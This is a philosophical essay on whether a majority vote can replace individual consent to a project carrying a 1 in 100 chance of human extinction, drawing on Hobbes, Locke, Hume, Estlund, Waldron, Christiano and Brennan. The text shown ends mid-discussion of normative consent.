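# Can a Democratic Vote Replace Individual Consent to Existential Risk?

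## The problem of people who refuse a risk that everyone must share

An existential risk is a chance of human extinction or of another catastrophe that would be equally permanent and universal. Some existential risks, such as asteroid impacts, come from nature. Others come from projects that people choose to carry out, and these involve risk imposition, which means exposing someone else to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm follows. Getting a person's permission is the usual way to make endangering them acceptable, while democracies usually settle public disputes by voting. Whether a vote can replace permission is an old problem in political philosophy, and it is hardest when the danger reaches everyone alive.

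The 60 per cent case is an invented example that illustrates the problem. A country of 340 million people, in a world of 8.2 billion, can carry out a project with large benefits, such as longer lives and much greater wealth. The project also has a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone on Earth. The country holds a vote, and 60 per cent approve. For simplicity, the example assumes that everyone in the country votes, including infants. Then 204 million people have voted yes and 136 million have voted no, but nobody has asked the other 7.86 billion people in the world. The yes voters make up about 2.5 per cent of the people the project might kill.

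A refuser is anyone whom the project would expose to the risk and who does not agree to it. May the project go ahead despite the refusers' objection, and if so, is it the vote that makes that permissible? We will assume, generously, that the count was honest, that the voters knew the 1 in 100 figure, and that the figure is right.

One in 100 is a very large risk by the standards that regulators use. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) reports that the most common proposals for the level below which a lethal risk is of no concern are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and that proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. He adds that people's acceptance of these levels does not make them acceptable. The project's risk is a hundred times greater than 1 in 10,000, and everyone on the planet would bear it at once.

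### What consent does for a patient

Medicine has the most developed practice of obtaining consent. A surgeon who cuts into an unwilling patient commits a grave wrong, but the same cut is permissible if the patient agrees. For that agreement to be valid, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the patient must be capable of deciding, understand the relevant risks, and choose voluntarily. When a capable adult refuses a substantial intervention, going ahead is wrong even if doctors recommend it, other people would benefit, and she had agreed several times before changing her mind. The entry allows an exception when third parties are in severe danger, and a government whose project would save many lives might try to use it.

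One layperson can therefore overrule many experts. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds, even at the risk of injury, and a research subject may leave a trial at any point. The refusal does not have to be well founded. *Informed Consent* describes a patient who refuses a safe and useful operation because he has misunderstood the medical facts. Even when there is no time to correct him, medical practice forbids forcing the operation on him. In the 60 per cent case, the majority will be tempted to say that the refusers have misjudged the odds. The majority may be right, but on the medical model that does not entitle anyone to proceed.

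Individual consent is a person's own informed and voluntary permission for an act that their refusal would have prevented. If a surgeon would have operated even if the patient had refused, the patient's agreement was not consent in this sense.

### Why a shared risk does not fit the model

In a drug trial with a 1 in 100 chance of death, researchers would enrol only people who agreed to take part. The country could not follow that practice with this project, because nobody can confine the danger to those who want the benefits, and people who refuse cannot escape it by emigrating. Letting a single refusal stop the project would allow one person to decide for 8.2 billion, but going ahead despite the refusal would mean that person's consent was never really needed.

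The usual argument against letting one person veto a shared risk is that the same rule would block nearly everything else people do. Hansson points out that if everyone could veto risks to themselves, you could forbid me to drive in your town, and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal because I would breathe the fumes. The result would be "a society of stalemates". The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* gives the example of an industry that society needs but whose emissions may disturb the neighbours. A few people who withheld consent could keep it from ever finding a site, to everyone else's disadvantage.

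The stalemate argument uses examples of small risks from things that nearly everybody does, such as driving and using a stove. A veto over all of those would make social life impossible, but a veto over projects with a 1 in 100 chance of extinction would not stop people from driving or cooking. The argument therefore defeats a general requirement of unanimous consent, but not a much narrower one that applies only to such projects.

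The narrower requirement still demands unanimity, which in practice is a prohibition, because among 8.2 billion people somebody will refuse anything, for good or bad reasons. Anyone who makes this demand should therefore be ready to defend a prohibition. Stopping the project may also expose people to a danger they had not agreed to bear, if the project was the best defence against some other existential risk. When some people refuse the project and others refuse to go without it, a unanimity rule provides no way to decide between them.

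Hansson has also argued against extending informed consent from medicine to engineering, land use planning and business. One of his reasons is that nobody can define the affected group precisely enough. Another is that it is unrealistic to give a veto to every individual whom an engineering project affects. The reason he considers most important is that asking for consent means presenting people with a finished proposal to accept or reject, which draws attention away from their part in the rest of the decision, including the search for alternatives. He concludes that informed consent does not apply to a company's dealings with groups, though it may still apply to its dealings with individual customers or employees.

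These reasons differ in strength for an existential risk. The affected group seems unusually easy to define because it is everyone alive, although children and people born between the vote and the disaster still make this somewhat difficult. The objection to finished proposals still applies in full, to a referendum as much as to a consent form. The voters in the 60 per cent case could only accept or reject a project that somebody else had designed, and could not ask for a slower version with a 1 in 10,000 risk.

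### Why people turn to a vote

If requiring unanimous consent is too demanding, something else has to justify exposing people to danger. In Hansson's account, each person has a prima facie right not to be put at risk by others, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. Hansson calls the problem of determining when it is overridden the exemption problem.

A simple answer is that the total benefit must be greater than the total risk. *Risk Ethics* calls this the collectivist principle and objects that, taken to extremes, it neglects individual rights, because a large enough gain to some people can justify any danger to others. The calculation is also peculiar in the 60 per cent case, where the expected number of deaths is 82 million but the project would kill either nobody or everyone. Hansson explains that averages are a good guide where many similar decisions even out, as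 they do for seat belts, but that no number of other decisions could even out a nuclear war. The opposite answer is that the benefit to each exposed person must outweigh her own risk. This protects individuals but lets a minority block almost any change.

Hansson's own proposal, which lies between these answers, is that exposing a person to a risk is permissible if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. I may endanger you by driving because you may endanger me by driving, and we both gain from having roads. This is attractive for ordinary technology, but it works badly for extinction, because reciprocity increases the risk to everyone. If ten countries each took an independent 1 per cent risk of killing everyone, the chance of extinction would be 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.6 per cent.

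Some philosophers appeal instead to hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk notes that John Rawls and John Harsanyi both reasoned this way but arrived at different rules. Rawls thought people would choose the society whose worst position is best, while Harsanyi thought they would choose the one with the highest expected utility. The entry expresses doubt that this thought experiment helps us deal with real risks any better than we could without it.

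All of these tests require judgement, such as whether the benefits are large enough and whether the system is equitable. Thoughtful people will disagree, somebody has to decide, and a vote at least counts each person's judgement equally. Governments already change traffic rules, and with them the number of road deaths, without asking each citizen. Similarly, *Informed Consent* suggests that democratic decisions should settle the remaining risk in research on anonymized health records, where few patients could assess the danger.

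In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, Ibo van de Poel (2015) compares three codes for research on human subjects, including the Nuremberg Code, and adapts their requirements to technologies whose risks are collective and partly unknown. In place of informed consent, he requires that people be informed, that they can influence how the experiment runs and when it stops, and that "democratically legitimized bodies" approve it. His sixteen conditions also require that subjects can withdraw, and that harm be reversible or, failing that, that somebody compensate for it. An existential risk meets neither of these requirements, whatever the vote. Van de Poel's framework supports democratic approval as one safeguard among many, but the 60 per cent would need it to be sufficient by itself.

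### Three claims about what the vote does

People who say that a vote settles the matter may mean quite different things by it.

They may mean that the vote is a form of consent. By taking part in a democracy, or perhaps just by living in one, the 136 million have agreed to whatever the majority decides. If so, the project wrongs none of them, for the same reason that surgery does not wrong a willing patient. This consent would be odd by medical standards, because *Informed Consent* notes that nobody can take back a vote once cast, whereas a patient can change her mind. It also would not cover the 7.86 billion people who live under other governments.

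Defenders of the vote may instead grant that the refusers never consented and hold that the decision binds them anyway. David Estlund defends this kind of authority in *Democratic Authority* (2007). He observes that most people have never consented to the state that rules them, so if states have authority, it must come from something else. His model is the jury trial. After a proper trial, a jailer has a duty not to release the convict, even one he believes is innocent, and would-be vigilantes have a duty to leave an acquitted defendant alone. Within limits, the verdict creates these duties even when it is wrong, and Estlund thinks democratic laws bind people in the same way.

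His example is an unjust tax law, and he stipulates that the tax leaves the payer enough for a decent life. A refuser in the 60 per cent case has no such assurance, so the tax example cannot show that the majority's authority extends to that case.

The most modest claim is that if 204 million people think the gamble is worth taking, their vote is some evidence that it is. The Condorcet jury theorem shows that if voters judge independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the electorate grows. These conditions are hard to meet when the public gets its information from the same few sources. Even if they are met, being right does not give the majority the right to decide. Estlund asks experts who think they should rule, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A person who refuses the risk can ask the same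 of a majority that claims only to be probably right.

The evidence claim and the authority claim are easy to confuse because Estlund gives accuracy a role in his account of authority. If fairness were all that mattered, he argues, a coin flip would do as well as an election, since it gives everyone the same influence by giving no one any. Nobody would accept a coin flip, and he thinks this is because we expect voting to do better than chance. But in his view, the procedure's general tendency to do better than chance helps make its results binding, even on losers who don't believe a particular result is correct.

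The three claims have different implications if the facts change. Suppose that a month after the vote, scientists find that the chance of extinction is really 1 in 20. Under the consent claim, the permission lapses, as a patient's would if her doctor had given her the wrong odds. Under the evidence claim, the vote now provides little evidence, because the voters were judging a different gamble. Under the authority claim, the decision might still stand until a new vote replaced it, much as a mistaken verdict stands until it is overturned on appeal. So when someone says that "the people have agreed", we need to know which of the three claims they mean.

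### Legitimacy and authority

Estlund also distinguishes legitimacy from authority, which people often conflate in ordinary talk. A state's commands are legitimate if the process that produced them makes it morally permissible for the state to issue and enforce them. Authority is the moral power to require or forbid actions by commanding. For example, the state lacks authority over you on a tax if its demand gives you no duty to pay, and it acts illegitimately if it is wrong for it to jail you for not paying.

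In the 60 per cent case, legitimacy concerns what the government may do, such as running the project and sending police to clear protesters from the gate. Authority concerns what the refusers must do. The protesters may have a duty to go home, or only a reason to fear the police. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on authority distinguishes the liberty to issue and enforce directives from the power to impose duties, and a government can have that liberty even if nobody is bound to obey. David Enoch, in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, remarks that nothing about democracy's connection to legitimacy or authority is obvious.

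Both of Estlund's definitions are about commands, and most of the people in the 60 per cent case receive none. The country orders its own citizens to pay for the project and not to interfere with it, but it puts the life of a farmer in Peru at risk without ordering her to do anything. Even if the vote makes the law binding at home, she can still ask why an election she had no part in should make it permissible to endanger her.

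These distinctions suggest an order for judging any claim that the people have agreed to a risk. The first question is whether those who lost the vote consented, either by voting or by living under a system of voting. If they did not, the second is what else could entitle a majority to bind them. Any answer assumes that the right people voted, so the third is who belongs to the demos, the set of people with a right to take part, and whether one nation can act for all the others. The fourth is how large the majority must be and what the voters must know. Finally, a right to life may put some risks beyond any majority, however large and well informed. One needs answers to these questions before assessing what courts have let legislatures impose and whether anyone has authorized the risk from advanced AI.

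## Whether voting amounts to consenting

People often agree to accept a decision before they know what it will be. When two neighbours take a boundary dispute to an arbitrator, both agree in advance to accept her ruling, and the one who loses cannot complain that he never agreed to it. If citizens have agreed to elections in the same way, the 136 million people who voted no could still have consented to the project.

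This argument requires an actual agreement by the person who lost the vote. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998) distinguishes personal consent from the consent of a majority of one's fellow citizens and the consent of one's ancestors, and finds personal consent by far the most convincing. A majority's authority over us seems to depend on our having personally agreed to majority government, and nobody could have authorized our ancestors to agree for us. A defender of the vote therefore has to find something each refuser did that counts as agreeing. Thomas Hobbes and John Locke made the best-known attempts.

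### Hobbes on authorization

In chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes explains how one person's act can count as another's by distinguishing the actor, who performs the act, from the author, who owns it. If an agent signs a contract on my instructions, the agent is the actor and I am the author, so the contract binds me as if I had signed it. A multitude likewise becomes a single person when one representative, either a man or an assembly, acts for it with the consent of each member in particular. Every member is then an author of whatever the representative does. Hobbes concludes in chapter 18 that a sovereign cannot wrong a subject, since nobody can complain of an act he himself authorized.

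Hobbes applies majority voting when the representative is an assembly whose members disagree. On his account, each no cancels one yes, and the votes left over are the voice of the assembly. In the 60 per cent case, 136 million noes would cancel 136 million yeses and leave 68 million yeses.

The cancelling rule identifies the assembly's decision, but it does not turn a no vote into a yes vote. The no voters are authors of the decision only because they had already agreed to let the assembly represent them. On Hobbes's account, then, a person is an author of the result if and only if she gave the original authorization, regardless of how or whether she voted on the project. Hobbes says children cannot be authors while they lack the use of reason, so the infants counted as voters in the 60 per cent case have authorized nothing.

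Hobbes sets a lower bar for the original authorization than most people now would. He holds that promises made out of fear are binding, and that anyone who refuses to submit to the sovereign the majority chose remains in a state of war with everyone else, who may kill him without injustice. But consent has to be voluntary, as it does in medicine, so submitting under threat of death does not count as consent.

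Even a genuine authorization may not extend to this project. Hobbes allows people to limit what their representative may do, and acts beyond those limits do not count as theirs. He also thinks that people set up a sovereign to stay alive, and that subjects keep the liberty to resist anyone who comes to kill them, including the sovereign's officers. It would be odd to read an agreement made to survive as permission to risk everyone's lives. A Hobbesian could answer that the sovereign judges what defence requires, and that wars also put subjects' lives at risk. That answer might apply to a project meant to prevent a worse catastrophe, but hardly to one meant to bring longer lives and greater wealth.

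Hobbes's argument does not extend to people in other countries. "No man is obliged by a covenant whereof he is not author," he writes, and a farmer in Peru has authorized neither the project nor the government that runs it.

### Locke's two steps

Locke argues in sections 95 to 99 of the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people are by nature free and equal, so nobody can come under another's political power without consenting. But he holds that once a number of people have each consented to form one community, the majority has a right to decide for the rest.

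Locke gives two reasons for the second step. The first is that a community is one body, which can move only one way at a time, so it must go where the greater force carries it. The second, practical reason is that a community could hardly decide anything if only unanimous decisions counted as its own, because unanimous consent is "next to impossible ever to be had". Illness and business keep some people away from the assembly, and those who attend have different opinions and conflicting interests. Locke compares joining a community on such terms to Cato's visit to the theatre, which the Roman entered only to walk out again.

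These are good reasons for founders to accept majority rule for most purposes. They are weaker as reasons to accept it for everything. A society that needed unanimity for every road and tax would soon fall apart, but a society that needed it only for projects that might kill everyone would not. Locke leaves room for this in section 99, where he says that the members give the majority all the power necessary to the ends for which they united, unless they expressly agreed on a number greater than a majority. He describes those ends as the preservation of lives, liberties and estates. So even someone who really had joined Locke's community could ask whether a 1 in 100 chance of extinction was within the power she gave up. (Locke also denies that people have an arbitrary power over their own lives to give away, which would limit the majority in another way.)

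Like Hobbes, Locke treats yes voters, no voters and abstainers alike. His remark about illness and business shows that he expected absences and thought the majority's decision would bind the absent too. The original agreement has to justify binding all of these people, but hardly anyone now alive has made such an agreement. Locke cannot appeal to the founders' consent, because he says in section 116 that a father's promises do not bind his children.

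Locke's solution is tacit consent. In section 119 he argues that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws while there. Owning land is enough, and so is lodging for a week or merely travelling on the highway. But he says that such consent does not make a person a member of the society, and that someone who has given no other kind of consent may sell their property and leave.

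### Hume's ship

David Hume attacked this argument in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He objected that a poor peasant or artisan who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no real choice about leaving his country. Saying that he consents by staying, Hume argued, is like saying that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep consents to the captain's rule by remaining there, though he could leave only by leaping into the ocean. The comparison applies to democracies as much as to monarchies. *The smartest person in the voting booth*, in the Seattle Review of Books, applies it to people who find themselves in a democratic nation they never chose.

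A defender of tacit consent may answer that emigration is easier now, at least for people with savings and a useful passport, but emigrating does not help anyone escape an existential risk. Suppose one of the refusers speaks fluent Spanish and has a job offer in Lima. If she objected to a tax, she could avoid it by moving, so if she stayed we might infer that she would rather pay the tax than leave. But if she objects to the project, her staying is no evidence that she accepts the risk, because her chance of dying would be 1 in 100 in Lima too. A government could have helped Hume's peasant, who could not afford to leave, by paying his fare, but paying hers would not reduce her risk.

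Tacit consent is sometimes real. When a chairman asks whether anyone objects to moving a meeting from Monday to Tuesday, silence is agreement. According to the Routledge encyclopedia, silence or inactivity is tacit consent when it amounts to a morally significant choice in a clear, noncoercive situation. Hume similarly says that implied consent is possible only "where a man imagines, that the matter depends on his choice." The people the chairman asks know that an objection might keep the meeting on Monday, but a resident of the country is equally exposed to the project whether she stays or leaves.

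Hume thought the truest case of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its government and laws. The nearest equivalent here is an immigrant who takes an oath of citizenship after the government has announced the vote, and who sincerely promises to abide by the result. She has perhaps consented to the procedure, as the neighbours consented to arbitration. But the project would have endangered her even if she hadn't taken the oath, and she may have become a citizen so that she could vote against it.

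Her case suggests that taking part in the vote might itself be the act of consent, whichever way one votes. Herbert Spencer made fun of this idea in *Social Statics* (1851). People tell a man who votes for the winner that he consented, a man who votes for the loser that he consented by taking part, and a man who stays at home that he cannot complain because he did not try to prevent the result. Spencer called it a rather awkward doctrine that a man consents whatever he does. A person who votes no may be using the only lawful means she has of stopping something others may do to her anyway. Similarly, a hostage who takes part in his kidnappers' vote on whether to release him has not agreed to stay if he loses.

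### Volmert's puzzle

The political theorist Andrew Volmert has posed a puzzle about how individual citizens could authorize anything in a large democracy. It goes like this:

1. To authorize something is to settle, by saying yes or no, whether it may go ahead.
2. In a large electorate, a single vote settles nothing, since the result would have been the same without it.
3. So no individual voter has authorized the result.

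In the 60 per cent case, more than 34 million yes voters would have had to change sides to defeat the project. If each person independently had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes, the probability that one person's vote would break a tie would start with about three million zeros after the decimal point. Even if everybody else voted by tossing a fair coin, the probability would be only about 1 in 23,000.

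The puzzle applies to the winners as well as the losers. If a yes voter had voted no, the project would still have gone ahead, so on this account she did not authorize it either.

Consent normally lets a person accept or refuse a danger to herself and leaves other people to make the same choice for themselves. A voter in the 60 per cent case cannot do this, because her vote either makes no difference or decides for everyone. If her vote broke a tie, she would settle whether the project went ahead for all 8.2 billion people, whereas a patient who signs a consent form decides only about her own operation. A vote in a small community would not count as consent either, since a deciding vote there would still decide for everyone else.

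Another response is that the people as a whole authorized the risk by voting for it, just as a company makes a contract by signing it. This reasoning works when the thing at stake belongs to the group. A company can sell its own building over the objections of some shareholders, but it cannot sell a shareholder's house, and a person's life is more like the house than the building. Calling the result the people's choice also tends to hide the disagreement among them. In *Medical vs. Democratic Consent*, the philosopher Matt Zwolinski points out that when a policy wins a vote, part of the public wanted it and another part wanted a rival policy.

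Volmert's own reply is that democratic authorization is only "virtual". The plainest reading of that word is that citizens relate to their government somewhat as if each of them had authorized it, although none of them has. The word already had a bad reputation in politics. In the 1760s, defenders of the British Parliament told the American colonists that Parliament represented them virtually, although they elected none of its members, and the colonists rejected the argument.

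There may still be good reasons to treat a democratic decision as if every citizen had authorized it, such as the fairness of the decision or the lack of better alternatives. But then those reasons justify the decision, and the authorization adds little. The Routledge encyclopedia makes the same criticism of most appeals to hypothetical consent. When someone argues that fully rational people would agree to an arrangement, she is really arguing that the arrangement is good, whether or not anyone agrees to it. The encyclopedia makes an exception for what a real person would have consented to if she had been able, which is how doctors justify treating an unconscious casualty. This exception doesn't cover the refusers, because they are able to consent and have refused.

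### Gould and Brennan on informed consent

A more recent exchange made the comparison with medicine explicit. Carol Gould, a philosopher at the City University of New York, gave a lecture in London called *How Democracy Can Inform Consent*. Its subtitle, as given in the Society for Applied Philosophy's *SAP Annual Lecture 2018*, names the internet and bioethics as its cases. In *Democracy as Uninformed Non‐Consent*, the philosopher Jason Brennan (2019) says Gould argues that democratic institutions can serve as mechanisms of informed consent, or at least could help to create regulations and other structures that make informed consent easier in medicine and elsewhere.

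Brennan rejects both ideas. He argues that democracies cannot be vehicles of consent, informed or otherwise, and that voters' ignorance and irrationality prevent democracy from filling even the more modest role. His title combines two separate arguments, that democracy is "non-consent" because a dissenter's refusal has no effect, and that it is "uninformed" because most voters know too little.

Brennan had explained the argument about dissenters more fully in a podcast interview about his book *Against Democracy* (2016) with Trevor Burrus and Aaron Ross Powell. He says a Jewish voter in the German election of 1932 might as well have voted for the Nazis or stayed at home, because it made no difference to what happened. He also retells a story by Robert Nozick about a slave whose master dies and leaves him to 10,000 other slaves, who own everyone collectively. At first they let him break ties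 when they split 5,000 to 5,000. Later they count his vote along with the rest. Brennan argues that the right to vote gives an individual very little control, and that democracy is meant to empower the majority anyway. He calls it hyperbole to conclude that citizens of democracies are slaves, and he concedes that a vote is more like a real say in a democracy of a couple of hundred people.

Brennan's argument about ignorance is different because better information could fix the problem it describes. In the interview, he says many voters are wrong about basic matters such as the unemployment rate, and that their mistakes are systematic, so they do not cancel out. Doctors would not accept consent from a patient this misinformed, but as Zwolinski notes, a voter need not know who the other candidate is. He finds this puzzling because political decisions authorize force and mainly affect other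 people, so one might expect the standard for voters to be higher. Estlund, who defends democracy, grants that a vote would be a stupid way to make a life-and-death medical decision, since most people do not know enough to make it wisely.

Philosophers disagree about how much a person must know before her consent counts. Millum and Bromwich, in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, argue that the requirement is minimal: she must understand that she is giving consent, how to exercise her right to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to consent to. This is a promising reply to Brennan's complaint about ignorance. A voter who knows that the project has a 1 in 100 chance of killing her, and that she is voting on whether to run it, might understand enough even if she knows no physics and cannot name the finance minister.

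But the reply does not help the no voters, who have no right to refuse. Their votes did not stop the project. They would be in the same position even if every voter were perfectly informed, which is why Brennan's argument about dissenters is the more important of the two for existential risk. It does not depend on his low opinion of voters or on any evidence about how well people judge risks.

Gould's more modest idea, that democracy can support informed consent, seems right about medicine. A legislature can require researchers to disclose risks and can punish doctors who operate on people who refused. Ignorant voters may make such laws worse, as Brennan fears, but the laws can still be better than none. They are laws about consent, however, because each patient can still refuse. With a shared existential risk, a legislature could require full disclosure, public hearings and a long period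 of reflection. These would be worth having, but a person who still objected afterward would face the same danger as everyone else.

### Who has agreed to what

People who vote no have the clearest claim not to have consented. Hobbes and Locke could count them as consenting only by relying on an earlier agreement to be governed by majorities, which most no voters never made. Even a real agreement would have to be weighed against their later, explicit refusal of this particular risk, and in medicine the later refusal prevails. Estlund argues that some refusals to consent have no force because the person had a duty to consent, but that is an argument for binding people who have not agreed.

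The 60 per cent case has no abstainers. If instead 100 million of the country's people stay at home and the other 240 million divide in the same proportion, the project wins by 144 million votes to 96 million, with the support of about 42 per cent of the population. Some of the abstainers do not care, some are ill, and some are so sure of the outcome that they see no point in voting. A few may mean their absence as a protest. It is hard to read their absence as any single message, and certainly not as "I accept a 1 in 100 chance of being killed". Silence at the meeting about Tuesday counts as agreement because a single objection might change the plan, whereas one more vote against the project would not change this result.

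Unlike the no voters, the yes voters did agree to something. Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* describes a man who is carried, asleep, into a room with someone he longs to talk to, and locked in. He wakes up delighted and stays willingly, although he could not have left. Locke says the man's stay is voluntary but he is not free. The yes voters are in much the same position, while the no voters are like the man on Hume's ship.

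A yes vote therefore falls short of individual consent, because voting no would not have protected the voter, but it still seems to have some moral force. If the project goes wrong, a yes voter who understood the odds and was not bribed or threatened cannot fairly complain that others gambled with her life against her will. The Routledge encyclopedia adds that a person gives binding consent only if she intends to. Somebody who voted yes because she thought the project was best for the country may not have intended to give up any claim of her own, although it is hard to favour this project without accepting the danger to oneself.

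Consent is even harder to infer if elected representatives approve the project without a referendum. Zwolinski observes that voters usually choose between candidates who each support many policies. A woman who voted for the governing party because of its housing policy has not waived a complaint about a project she had never heard of.

A yes voter can also waive only her own complaint. She cannot accept the danger for her neighbour who voted no or for the farmer in Peru, just as a patient cannot sign another patient's consent form. So even in this reduced sense, at most the yes voters have consented, not the people as a whole.

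## What else could entitle a majority to bind those who refuse

Governments enforce many laws on people who never agreed to them. A driver who thinks the speed limit is absurd still has to pay the fine, and hardly anybody thinks her disagreement excuses her. Most defenders of democracy therefore base a majority's authority over people who refuse on something other than consent. Some appeal to the respect we owe people who disagree with us, or to a public form of equality. Others argue that refusing would be wrong, or that majorities get better results. All four arguments justify the speed limit fairly well, but the project in the 60 per cent case might kill the driver and everyone else.

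A sound defence of democracy may not cover this case. Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, uses the term "authority gaps" for the fact that states make and enforce some laws that do not morally bind the people subject to them. So one can accept that a majority has authority over taxes and traffic but deny that it has authority over the project.

### Wolff's case against majority authority

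Robert Paul Wolff thought the gap covered everything. In *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), he argued roughly as follows:

1. To accept someone's authority is to do what he commands because he commands it, whatever you think of the act.
2. Everyone has a duty to be autonomous, which means deciding for herself what she ought to do and taking responsibility for it.
3. So nobody can accept authority without neglecting that duty.

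Wolff allowed one exception, a unanimous direct democracy in which every citizen votes on every law and nothing passes unless all agree. A citizen who obeys such a law is carrying out her own decision. Majority rule does not qualify, because the losers must carry out a decision they rejected. Wolff thought a promise made before the vote to go along with the majority might well bind them, but that they would give up their autonomy by making it.

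In the 60 per cent case, Wolff's rule would give every refuser a veto. It would also give every driver a veto over the speed limit, which few people would accept. The German law professor Reinhold Zippelius (1987), in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*, accepts that the minority loses some self-determination and says it would be unrealistic and dishonest to deny this. He criticizes Rousseau for denying it by claiming that people who vote against the general will are mistaken and that the community only forces them to be free. Zippelius defends majority rule on the ground that it gives the greatest possible number the greatest possible say, which is as close to self-determination for all as real conditions permit.

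This is a good answer to Wolff, because falling short of something nobody can have is no great objection to majority rule. But it takes into account only how many people lose a vote, not how much each of them loses. A refuser who loses a vote on the speed limit gets home a few minutes later, while one who loses a vote on the project could die. Wolff's argument is also about obedience, and obeying every law would not protect refusers from the project. Even if he is wrong and they owe the majority some obedience, the majority still needs a justification for endangering them.

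### Equal respect for people who disagree

Jeremy Waldron's *Law and Disagreement* (1999) begins with a situation he calls the circumstances of politics. People need a common course of action, but they disagree about what it should be. His argument for majority rule can be put like this:

1. Reasonable people disagree in good faith about justice and the common good, and they need a common decision anyway.
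2. Respecting them as equals means giving each person's opinion as much weight as possible without giving anyone else's less.
3. Majority decision does this.
4. So the losers owe the decision respect, even though they think it is wrong.

A refuser might say that this cannot apply to her, because her right to life is at stake. Waldron would reject this objection because he thinks people also disagree in good faith about which rights they have. For that reason, he opposes letting judges overrule legislatures about rights. On his view, citizens should also debate and vote on whether anyone has a right against a 1 in 100 risk.

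She might do better to deny that a common decision is needed. Everyone is worse off without a rule about which side of the road to drive on, whereas she would be perfectly happy with no project. But banning the project is a common decision too. If some engineers start building it with private money, the police must either stop them or leave them alone, and 204 million people think the police should leave them alone. One group's opinion has to prevail, and it is hard to explain to the 204 million why it should be the smaller group's. Waldron's argument therefore applies to more of this case than the refusers would like.

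But this argument only shows how to treat people's opinions fairly. Imagine six housemates who share one water tank and have no other water. Five of them want to put an experimental drug in it, and they win a fair vote five to one. The sixth had an equal vote, all six drink the same water, and they had to decide together because there is only one tank. She can still complain that the others drugged her, even though they did not ignore her opinion.

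Waldron could reply that the housemates also disagree about whether this complaint is good, and that somebody has to settle that too. That is true, and a serious problem for anyone who wants to limit majorities. But he also accepts that a majority can decide fairly and still do something unjust. A fair count gives the sixth housemate a reason to take the result seriously, but no reason to think the others are entitled to drug her.

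### Public equality and permanent minorities

Thomas Christiano's *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) bases democracy on the principle of public equality, which the University of Arizona's page on the book explains as the requirement that law and policy treat people as equals in ways they can see. Christiano starts from the premise that justice requires advancing everyone's interests equally. But people disagree about what that involves, make mistakes, and are biased toward their own interests. It is therefore not enough to assure a citizen that wise people have weighed her interests fairly. She must be able to check that she was treated as an equal, and she can do that by seeing whether she had the same say as everyone else. Christiano concludes that a person who disregards a democratic decision puts her own judgement above her fellow citizens' and so treats them as inferiors.

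Christiano also uses the principle of public equality to limit what majorities may do. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, he morally grounds democracy, liberal rights and an economic minimum in this principle, so it supports both the authority of democracy and the limits to it. The rights include freedom of conscience, private pursuits and association, according to *The Limits of Democratic Authority* (Ten, 2011). An assembly that takes these rights from some citizens publicly treats them as inferiors, and it cannot then appeal to public equality to demand their obedience.

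These limits may not exclude the project. The president and the woman who cleans her office each had one vote and would face the same 1 in 100 chance of death. If only rich people could afford the longer lives, the cleaner could see that she was running a risk for other people's benefit, and she would have a good complaint under Christiano's principle. But the government could answer that complaint by sharing the benefits equally, and she might still refuse.

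The economic minimum does not settle whether to exclude the project either. Extinction would leave everyone without that minimum, but the project has a 99 per cent chance of taking nothing from anybody, and governments also build roads on which some people will die. To exclude the project but allow the roads, we would need a limit on how much risk is compatible with treating someone as an equal, which the principle does not specify.

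Zippelius thinks majority rule depends on the idea that each person's moral judgement counts equally, so no majority may abolish anyone's continuing, equal right to take part. He connects this limit with the German constitution, which protects democracy and human dignity from any majority. Extinction would end political participation more completely than any dictator could. The yes voters will object that they are accepting a small chance of extinction, not trying to cause it. But suppose a parliament passed a law under which an official draws one ball from an urn containing 99 white balls and one black, and democracy ends for ever if the ball is black. The law would surely violate Zippelius's limit, even if drawing a white ball made everyone rich. A 1 in 100 chance of extinction seems no better.

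According to the University of Arizona page, Christiano also thinks that persistent minorities weaken democratic authority, as does failing to provide a basic minimum, whereas violations of democratic and liberal rights exceed that authority altogether. A persistent minority is a group that loses nearly every vote that matters to it. If speakers of a second language make up 15 per cent of a country and the rest always vote together on schools, broadcasting and road signs, the minority has equal votes but almost no chance of using them to get anything, and its members can see that the country is run on other people's terms.

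The refusers may not be a permanent minority. They probably include people of every party, many of whom won the last vote on taxes or housing. But if cautious people make up 40 per cent of the population and the country proposes a project like this every few years, they will lose every time, and the majority's claim to bind them will weaken as the risks add up. A country can reduce this problem for a language minority by letting it run its own schools, but it cannot shield cautious people from a project that endangers everyone.

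### When refusing would be wrong

Estlund's theory of normative consent offers the majority a more direct answer to a refuser. His example in *Democratic Authority* is a flight attendant who tells a passenger to help the injured after a crash. The passenger says he does not accept her authority. Estlund thinks that it is wrong for him to refuse, that his refusal therefore has no effect, and that he has the same duty to obey her as if he had agreed. Applied to democracy, the argument is this:

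1. If it would be wrong to refuse an authority, a refusal is void, and the person is bound as though she had consented.
2. Every society urgently needs a way to make and enforce laws that does better than chance and that no reasonable point of view has grounds to reject.
3. Democracy meets this need, so it would be wrong to refuse its authority.
4. Therefore democracy has authority over people who refuse it.

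Hall (2024), in *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority*, argues that urgent cases do not reveal a duty to consent. He thinks people in them have a duty to complete an urgent task. Following a leader may be the efficient way to do it, but they can follow her without consenting to her authority. He adds that even if they did have to consent, they would have reason to obey only orders that serve the task, so the passenger could refuse if the flight attendant told him to hand over his wallet.

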